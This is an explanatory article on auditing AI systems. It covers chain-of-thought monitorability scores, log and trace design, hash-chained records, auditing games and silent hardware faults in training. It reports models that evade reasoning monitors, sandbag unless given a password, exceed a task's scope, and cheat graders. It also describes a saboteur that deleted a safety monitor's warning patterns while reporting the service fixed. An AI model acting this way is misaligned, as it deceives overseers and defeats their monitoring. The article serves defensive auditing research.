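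g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 real cases and wrongly flags 5 of 100 others has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25. The more common F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If 90% of trajectories contain the behaviour, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.95 but a g-mean² of zero. Models differ in how often they misbehave, so F1 could rank them differently even if they were equally easy to monitor.

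### Separating real effects from noise

Intervention tests need a further adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint, the total effect is TE = p₁ − p₀, and the hint accounts for a fraction TE/p₁ of the hinted answers in runs that include it. For example, if a model chooses the hinted option in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 18 of 30 with it, TE is 0.40 and TE/p₁ is two thirds, so the hint explains about 12 of the 18 answers. Scoring should not penalize a monitor for finding no influence in the other six.

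Originally, Guan and colleagues kept every question with a positive estimated effect. This let in many questions on which the hint did nothing, because random variation makes about half of such estimates positive. They now split the 30 runs of each version at random into groups of 18 and 12. The larger groups decide whether a question counts, which requires:

TE > 1.96 × SE(TE)

where SE is the standard error. The smaller groups supply the score. If the hinted answer appears in 3 of 18 runs without the hint and 10 of 18 with it, the effect is 0.39 and the threshold is about 0.29, so the question qualifies. With 6 of 18 instead of 10, the effect is 0.17 against a threshold of 0.28, and the question drops out. Using separate runs for the score matters, because a question that qualified through luck would otherwise carry the same luck into the result.

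The new filter overturned one of Guan and colleagues' own findings, an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance during a large reinforcement learning run. The model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, and the monitor was losing points for failing to explain ordinary mistakes. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few to report. An auditor who sees a monitorability score fall should therefore check how many cases it is based on. For tests without an intervention, Guan and colleagues report results from as few as three positive cases, where a single miss lowers the true positive rate by 33 percentage points.

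### What the tests found

Guan and colleagues, whose work OpenAI summarizes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or the full record. Detection was much better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions and final answer alone, and was generally best with the full record.

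Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore reach about the same capability with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power overall, which Guan and colleagues call a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring in many of the tests.

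Most of the models the researchers tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. The tests did detect a decline in models deliberately trained to write less informative reasoning, so the favourable results were not simply due to an insensitive test. However, the researchers describe monitorability as generally quite low when the monitor has access only to actions or short chains of thought.

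### Whether models can steer their reasoning

These results hold only as long as models don't adapt their reasoning to the monitor, so OpenAI also measures controllability, the share of tasks on which a model follows an instruction about how to write its chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in capital letters. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% in March 2026. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

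By September, the results were much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability with separate tests for ordinary and adversarial conditions. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the card's controllability scores from a set of more than 13,000 tasks, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
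| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three scores cover the same range of lengths, so they are better evidence of a trend than comparing Astra's 60.9% with the 0.3% from March.

Controllability measures an ability that a model may not use, so OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra then wrote substantially less reasoning in some cases, and wrote none in some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings. Its monitorability fell further when OpenAI explicitly instructed it to evade monitoring.

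OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags.

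The lower number of flags is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if monitorability had stayed the same. A model can produce fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to see. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the limits of monitoring.

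Astra's reasoning was still informative in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope. According to Financial Express, AISI found that Astra often recognised the scope in its reasoning and then went beyond it. Readers could tell from the reasoning that the model had understood the limit, which they could not tell from its actions alone.

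### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how the way developers build models affects monitorability. Its two indirect measures are controllability and how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second is relevant because a model that can work out a plan internally depends less on writing it down.

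The ability to reason without writing improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text. It is 4 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, and 2 if that probability is 0.5. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid the effect without giving up capability. Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Developers have more choice there because they decide what data to use and what to reward, including whether a grader sees the chain of thought.

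The conclusion about reinforcement learning differs from that of Guan and colleagues, who found that it had no material effect on monitorability. Both can be right, because Guan and colleagues measured how well a monitor detected behaviour, while the later study measured whether the model could change its reasoning on request. A model could gain that ability well before the ability affected a monitor's results in ordinary use. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

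### When adding the reasoning made a monitor worse

The most direct evidence that reasoning does not always help a monitor comes from the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports a result from AISI in which a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the model's actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

The 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be about five times its standard error even with only 100 violations in each condition. But the g-mean² score also depends on the false alarm rate. If false alarms were equally common in both conditions, the score fell by about 40%, because the true positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49. If the monitor with actions alone wrongly flagged 40% of harmless sessions and the monitor with the reasoning wrongly flagged only 1%, both would score about 0.49. An auditor would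 need the false alarm rates to conclude that one monitor was better overall. For severe violations, though, a miss rate of 51% would be unacceptable however few false alarms there were.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, monitored a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs missed 40% of the cheating, while one that also read its reasoning missed 5%. Access to the reasoning also generally improved detection in later tests by Guan and colleagues.

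These studies used different violations and monitors, so their figures don't measure how much monitorability declined from 2025 to 2026. But they also used different models, and the less favourable result comes from the line of models with the highest reported controllability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The effect of giving monitors the reasoning therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, and a good result on one kind of violation should not reassure an auditor about another.

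AISI sees the decline as part of a wider trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-deployment tests, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), notes that developers typically use one frontier model to review both the actions and the reasoning of another, the arrangement that did worse in the test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

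Despite the weaker result, auditors can still use the reasoning by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, then investigating whatever either flags. In AISI's test, this pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because it would have caught everything the actions-only monitor caught. The number of false alarms would be at most the sum of the two monitors' false alarms.

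## What logs must record, and how well auditors find planted faults

An auditor needs a record of a session to replay it, check which model produced it or resample its reasoning. Baltes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record. An interaction log holds the prompts and replies that pass through the model's interface. A runtime trace holds what happened in between: every tool call with its arguments and result, any plans the model wrote, and the files and instructions the software actually loaded.

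Suppose an online shop's AI agent grants a customer's refund request. The interaction log contains only the request and a friendly reply. The runtime trace might also show that the agent looked up the order, learned that it had arrived 41 days earlier, and had a policy file with a 30-day limit in its input. In that case, the agent broke a rule it could read. If the software never loaded the policy file, the configuration is at fault instead. A list of available files would not distinguish these cases, so the trace must record which files the software loaded into the agent's input.

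### The fields of a log entry

Here is an invented entry for the refund session, with the fields an auditor would need to rerun it.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Session 4417, entry 12, 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Notice missing entries or match the session to outside events |
| Model checkpoint | Hash of the weights: 9f3a… | Load the same weights, since one product name can cover several versions |
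| Software and hardware | Engine version, CUDA 12.8, one H100 | Tell a harmless rounding difference from a fault |
| Precision and kernels | BF16 weights and cache, name of attention kernel | Reproduce the logits |
| Batch record | 16 requests, chunks of 2,048 tokens, 1,200 tokens from cache | Replay exactly, unless the engine was in a deterministic mode |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 52881 | Repeat the random draws or test whether the recorded tokens fit them |
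| System prompt and loaded files | Full text, refund policy version 3 | Tell whether the instructions or the model caused the error |
| Full input | Text and token numbers | Rerun anything |
| Written reasoning | "The customer seems upset, so…" | Resample a sentence or run a monitor on the reasoning |
| Tool call and result | Look up order 8812: delivered 41 days ago | Tell whether the tool misled the model, or rerun the session if the database has changed |
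| Output | "I've approved your refund." | Compare a rerun with the original |

Token IDs are worth logging because a model can write the same text with different tokens, and a rerun that splits that text differently starts from a different input.

Collecting all this information takes some work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions can come partly from a benchmark, partly from the model's provider and partly from the scaffold, the software that supplies the agent with tools and prompts. Plans can also be hard to find. The coding agent Claude Code puts its plan in a document the user can open, while the agent framework LangGraph keeps it in the program's internal state. Baltes and colleagues recommend open formats with a documented structure, such as OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative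 AI or OpenInference, so that different tools can read the same log. A customer of a closed commercial agent may see none of its tool calls, and can then only state which fields are missing.

Logs should record tool results as carefully as the model's own text. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered the leak only later, and they could not have seen it in a log that left out tool results.

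Retrieved documents can also contain text disguised as instructions to the model, an attack known as prompt injection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging each document's identifier, source and search rank, along with a hash of the passage used, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. An investigator can then check whether a web page still contains the text the agent read. The paper also proposes logging where in the prompt the software inserted outside text, because models tend to give more weight to instructions near the end.

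A session log starts with finished weights, so an auditor of the training needs further records:

- For the data, the source of each document, the version of the filtering code and the order in which the model saw the documents.
- For the code and configuration, every change with its date, including changes made at a restart in the middle of a run.
- For the grader, the exact text it received, its scoring instructions, its version and its score.

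Kirgis and colleagues ask that evaluation logs record the grader's input, instructions and decision, because grading is a source of error. In reinforcement learning, the grader's input also shows whether the grader could see the chain of thought.

### Making changes visible

A complete log is poor evidence if the company can quietly edit it after an incident. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring records among the threats to AI applications. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry e from the entry itself and the hash before it:

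hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 5 and 30 give the hashes 12, 89 and 53. If someone later changes the 5 to a 6, the hashes become 12, 90 and 60. A forger could restore the final 53 by also changing the 30 to 23, but real hash functions such as SHA-256 make it practically impossible to find a substitute like that.

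A company that controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recompute every later hash, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, say every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it lets the outsider detect any later change to the entries it covers. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every session. An auditor can test for missing sessions by running some of their own and looking for them in the log. If the logging software drops 2% of sessions at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 150 test sessions will be missing.

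### Retention, privacy and trade secrets

Apart from any legal duty, how long a company should keep its logs depends on how long faults take to surface. The sampling bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks, so a company that deleted its logs after seven days would have lost the earliest affected outputs before anyone looked for them. Storage is seldom a good reason to delete text, because an agent run of 13 million tokens takes up roughly 50 megabytes at about four bytes per token.

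Privacy is a better reason, because logs contain whatever users typed. Baltes and colleagues tell researchers who publish traces to remove personal details, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark every change. Readers can still follow a redacted log, but nobody can replay it exactly, because placeholders change the model's input. For exact replay, someone has to keep the original log under restricted access.

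A company can redact a log without breaking its hash chain if the software hashes each field separately and chains those hashes. The company can then delete a customer's message and keep its hash. Anyone who later produces a copy of the message can prove that it matches the original. The software should add a random value to each field before hashing it, because otherwise a reader could hash every possible phone number and see which one matches.

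Trade secrets raise a similar problem. System prompts, graders and full reasoning are valuable to competitors, and giving an auditor a copy creates another opportunity for theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers auditors who work within the company and report to its board. It finds that access to logs and code improves the assurance these auditors can give but increases the security risk. Its options for limiting the risk include tiered access, a clean room for inspecting material, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. Kirgis and colleagues likewise recommend combining redaction with restricted access for independent evaluators.

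### Searching thousands of trajectories

Modern evaluations produce more logs than anyone can read, so auditors need tools to search them. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, records evaluation runs in a standard format, and a companion library, Inspect Scout, searches them with programs called scanners. A scanner can look for fixed patterns or use a language model to judge each transcript. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to help people search and summarise transcripts, and to refine the instructions a model follows when labelling them.

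Dubois and colleagues show why keyword searches can miss refusals. Their agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises, and a few transcripts suggested that the models were declining parts of the work. The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases, but the models refused in many different ways, some without any of these words. A language model can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, though it makes mistakes of its own. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent with GPT-5 as the judge on 2,184 transcripts, and its researchers rewrote their questions step by step until most were decision trees.

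An auditor can correct a count for the judge's mistakes by first comparing its labels with human labels on a sample. If π is the true share of transcripts with some behaviour, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR the share of other transcripts that it flags by mistake, then:

share flagged = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Suppose the judge flags 160 of 2,000 transcripts, or 8%, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. Solving for the true share of incidents, π, gives 4%, or 80 transcripts. The judge flagged 64 of these, and its other 96 flags are false alarms. For rare and serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise accepting false alarms to miss fewer cases, since a person can check a short list of flags by hand.

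Auditors of long runs also need to see events in order. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source package, built on Inspect Scout, that places tool use, messages, token counts and a judge's labels on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. They applied it to a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's nearly 13 million tokens. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign that the agent spent a sustained period forming hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper might not have guessed.

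These analyses are hard to reproduce because the results depend on the judge, its instructions and the choice of runs. Pilditch and colleagues keep the transcripts, the selection of runs, the category definitions, the judge's settings, the analysis code and the stored labels. Others can check the published analysis even if rerunning the judge produces different labels. Transect can also run one judge several times, or run several judges, and report how often they agree. Judges that make the same mistake will agree on a wrong label, so only a comparison with an expert's labels shows whether they are right.

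### How reading logs doubled a benchmark score

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, the simulated airline service desk where agents must follow a written policy. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, which suggests a fault in the task. Two judge models then read each prompt, log, submission and official answer, but not the score, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

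Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models, the chance of solving a task in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages are equivalent to solving 10.4 of 50 tasks before the removal and 10 of 25 after it. The removed tasks had contributed almost nothing to the score, which nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. Removing 25 sound but very difficult tasks would have had the same effect, so the increase doesn't show that the faults were real. The manual check is evidence that they were, as are another group's earlier reports of many of the same faults.

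The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often. That comparison covers only 13 tasks.

Logs can also reveal inflated scores. The cases Kirgis and colleagues collected include hacking agents that found the answers to their exercises in online blogs.

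### Games with a hidden fault

The faults in τ-Bench were accidental, so nobody knows how many the researchers missed. In an auditing game, the organisers plant a fault and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it, so their success rate can be measured. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that pursued high reward in unintended ways and had been trained further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

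Anthropic then built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning the same game. An auditor who could only chat with the model would have had neither. The paper also reports that another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Later that year Anthropic released *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that turns short written instructions into test conversations, after trying it on 14 frontier models.

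A game in which every model has a fault rewards auditors for being suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore included harmless models as well as models that deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that a model really was holding back. It had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, and the gain had to be significant in McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where the two results differ:

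χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions the model solves only with the password, and c is the number it solves only without it. With 100 questions, b = 15 and c = 3 give a gain of 12 points and a χ² of 8.0, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If b = 25 and c = 15, the gain is 10 points but χ² is only 2.5, so the difference could easily be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the underperforming ones.

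### Comparing automated auditors

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a trigger. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from fictional documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, either on examples of evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalised confessions.

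The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. These are some of the success rates, with 16 attempts per model:

| Additional tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
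| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The auditor fixes the opening of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, which writes many varied prompts, the three best tools were no better than chatting. The agent often ignored them, and it never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's summaries helped it find models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without the summaries), but it found fewer models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60).

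How a model acquired its fault affected detection about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and then been trained to imitate evasive answers. It found 22.2% in models that had learned from conversations and then been through KTO, and for those models no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. Allowing the agent ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where a developer given one true finding and nine false ones would have a lot of checking to do.

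### A person and an automated auditor together

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, and a researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time.

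In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the monitor's lists of warning patterns, then reported in its final message that the service was working again. Only the record of its edits in the runtime trace shows the deletion.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost in its overall report and average scores. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2, for example, the overall average is still only about 2.04. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would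 have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

By contrast, human auditors with full activity logs did little better than chance in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, Redwood Research, November 2026). Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37–0.77 that includes the chance value of 0.5.

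### Why natural faults may look different

Organisers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model further on one topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so an auditing tool may be detecting the extra training more than the fault. A fault that develops gradually over a long reinforcement learning run might leave no such trace. The best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested, text continuation, also worked mainly on models that had learned from documents. It may have worked by drawing out text like those documents, and a natural fault would not normally come with documents describing it.

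Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a model that developed a fault by accident may show it openly or admit to it when asked. The 58% success rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how often auditors would find natural faults.

The proportion of models that are faulty also affects how often a flag is correct. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If three models in five are faulty, as in Anthropic's January game, 96% of the flagged models are faulty. If one in 100 is faulty, only 15% of the flagged models are. Organisers can also plant only the faults they have thought of, so even a perfect record in these games is weak evidence of how auditors would do with a kind of fault that nobody has imagined.

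## Finding faults in the training run itself

Natural faults can enter a training run without anyone noticing. A defective chip may corrupt a few numbers among trillions, or a programming mistake may send a grader text it should not receive. Some of these faults disturb the measurements the training software records at every step, while others leave them all looking normal.

### Signals and alarms

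At each step of pretraining, the software computes the loss, which is the cross-entropy of the model's predictions on a batch of text. It then computes the gradient, a list g with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The gradient norm summarises the size of the whole list:

‖g‖ = √(Σᵢ gᵢ²)

In reinforcement learning, developers also watch the average reward and the divergence between sampler and trainer, which rounding alone can keep slightly above zero.

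| Sudden change | Harmless or ordinary causes | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps | An unusual batch of text | Corrupted data, steps that change the weights too much, a chip that miscalculates |
| Gradient norm jumps | A batch unlike the recent ones | The same faults, sometimes before the loss reacts |
| Reward falls | Harder tasks | A broken grader or tool |
| Reward rises | The model has learned something useful | The model has learned to fool the grader |
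| Divergence rises | A software update that changes rounding | A sampler with outdated weights |

An alarm compares each new value x with recent ones. The simplest version goes off when:

x > m + k s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation over, for example, the last 1,000 steps, and the developer chooses k. The comparison has to use recent steps because the loss falls during training, so a value that was normal in the first week may be abnormal in the fifth.

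If the gradient norm has averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 0.49. With normally distributed values, about 135 of every 100,000 healthy steps would set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, or 0.55, almost eliminates false alarms but misses a fault that pushes the norm to 0.52. Gradient norms often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so it is safer to count how many steps in a stretch known to be healthy would have crossed each candidate threshold.

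One spike can also prevent the alarm from detecting the next. For the five values 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.39 and 4.0, the mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 1.61. With k = 5, the threshold is about 9.2, so a second spike of 4.0 would not set off the alarm. The median of the same values is 0.40, and the median distance from it is 0.01. An alarm based on medians would have a threshold of about 0.47, using the usual factor of 1.48 to make the distance comparable to a standard deviation.

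Neither version catches slow changes. If a model gradually learns to exploit its grader, the reward and its recent average rise together. To detect this, a developer needs a fixed reference, such as a second grader not used in training.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

Most hardware failures are obvious because they stop the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining at Meta, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

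In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, and training continues with it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 training interruptions to this problem. Google's engineers expected it to affect the training of their first Gemini models every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023).

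*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from Meta, for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical errors. That is a larger share than the six in 419 for Llama 3, but the category may be broader, since it includes calculations that visibly failed. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, an average of about five per server. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

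Google's data suggest that large clusters usually contain some chips like this. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption after passing the manufacturer's tests. It also reports on checks added to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. Known defective AI chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking.

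By these figures, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 that corrupt data, and together they would produce a wrong output roughly every three days. This estimate is rough because operators remove the defective chips they know about, which lowers the rate, while some chips fail far more often than the median, which raises it.

### When the loss curve looks normal

To see what corruption does to a model, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. Healthy servers then produced identical results, so any difference between a faulty server's results and a healthy one's came from corruption.

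The errors were irregular. One server calculated correctly for 450 steps before its weights began to diverge. On several servers, some individual results were wrong by more than 100 times their correct value, but the resulting error in the gradient was small, with a norm at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's. In pretraining, the faulty servers' loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy server's, while their weights drifted steadily away from its weights.

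Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions. Most models from faulty servers scored about as well as the model from the healthy server, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training questions had been reordered. In the one severe failure, on a reading test called CosmosQA, the loss spiked near the end of training on one server, and the resulting model scored zero, against 90.8% for the healthy server. On another test, the same faulty server produced a model that scored 84.7%, slightly better than the healthy server's 83.8%.

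These results make close agreement in training loss, a common form of reassurance, less convincing. Meta now trains on AMD's GPUs as well as NVIDIA's, and the new hardware brought new failures, including silent corruption. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that training losses for tens of models agree within 0.3% between the two vendors' GPUs. Agreement this close makes a gross numerical fault unlikely, but most of Ma's corrupted runs would have passed the same test.

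Checks for impossible numbers also catch few errors. Many programs look for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Only 1.01% of the corrupted results were NaN or infinity. The rest were wrong but looked ordinary, though some could still become NaNs later in a long training calculation.

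Other researchers look for better signals by injecting errors into small models. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found short spikes in the loss, the gradient norm and the attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They could largely undo the harm by recomputing the latest step after an alarm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the effect of an error in the forward pass depends heavily on its location. Errors in the queries and keys, from which the model computes its attention logits, caused lasting deviations, so they recompute that part and monitor others, which adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time. Both groups worked with models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and Ma's team points out that injected errors may not resemble those of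 real faulty chips.

### Finding the faulty chip by replay

When a metric looks suspicious, a developer has to decide whether the data or the hardware caused it. Deterministic replay settles this by repeating the step:

1. Restore the weights from just before the step and load the same batch of data.
2. Run the step again, with every calculation in the same order.
3. Compare the two results. If they differ, something miscalculated.
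4. Compare checksums, short codes computed from each chip's intermediate results, to find the chip where the difference began.

For instance, four chips might give the checksums 17, 42, 8 and 63 in the first run and 17, 42, 9 and 63 in the second, which suggests that the third chip may be faulty. The software has to take the checksums before the chips exchange results, because afterwards one wrong number affects every chip's checksum.

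Without determinism, rounding differences would change the result of nearly every replay, and the comparison would be useless. Identical results don't fully rule out a hardware fault, because a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same error twice. A thorough test therefore also repeats the step on a different chip.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's engineers replayed about 0.25% of training steps and that 6% of those replays revealed real corruption. Out of 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays, 15 real faults and 235 false alarms. This many false alarms is acceptable because each one requires repeating only one step. In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and the engineers then had to redo all the steps it might have affected. With replay, they identified most faulty chips within minutes.

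The rate of 15 faults per 100,000 steps is a minimum, because the engineers replayed only steps with suspicious metrics, and Ma's experiments suggest that many corrupted steps look normal.

Other companies use determinism to test servers outside the main run. Meta has a server train on fixed data for a fixed number of steps, then compares its checkpoint with those from other runs. A healthy server should produce an identical one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar test for single machines at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and a replay test for faults that involve several machines. When ByteDance can't quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes the whole group. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, this could mean removing eight machines when only one or two were faulty.

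Google has also built replay into its latest training chip, Ironwood. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that repeats randomly chosen operations on neighbouring circuits that would otherwise be idle. Because the second calculation uses different circuits, it can expose a defect that would produce the same error again on the original ones. The unit doesn't slow down training, and it has found defective chips that every other test missed.

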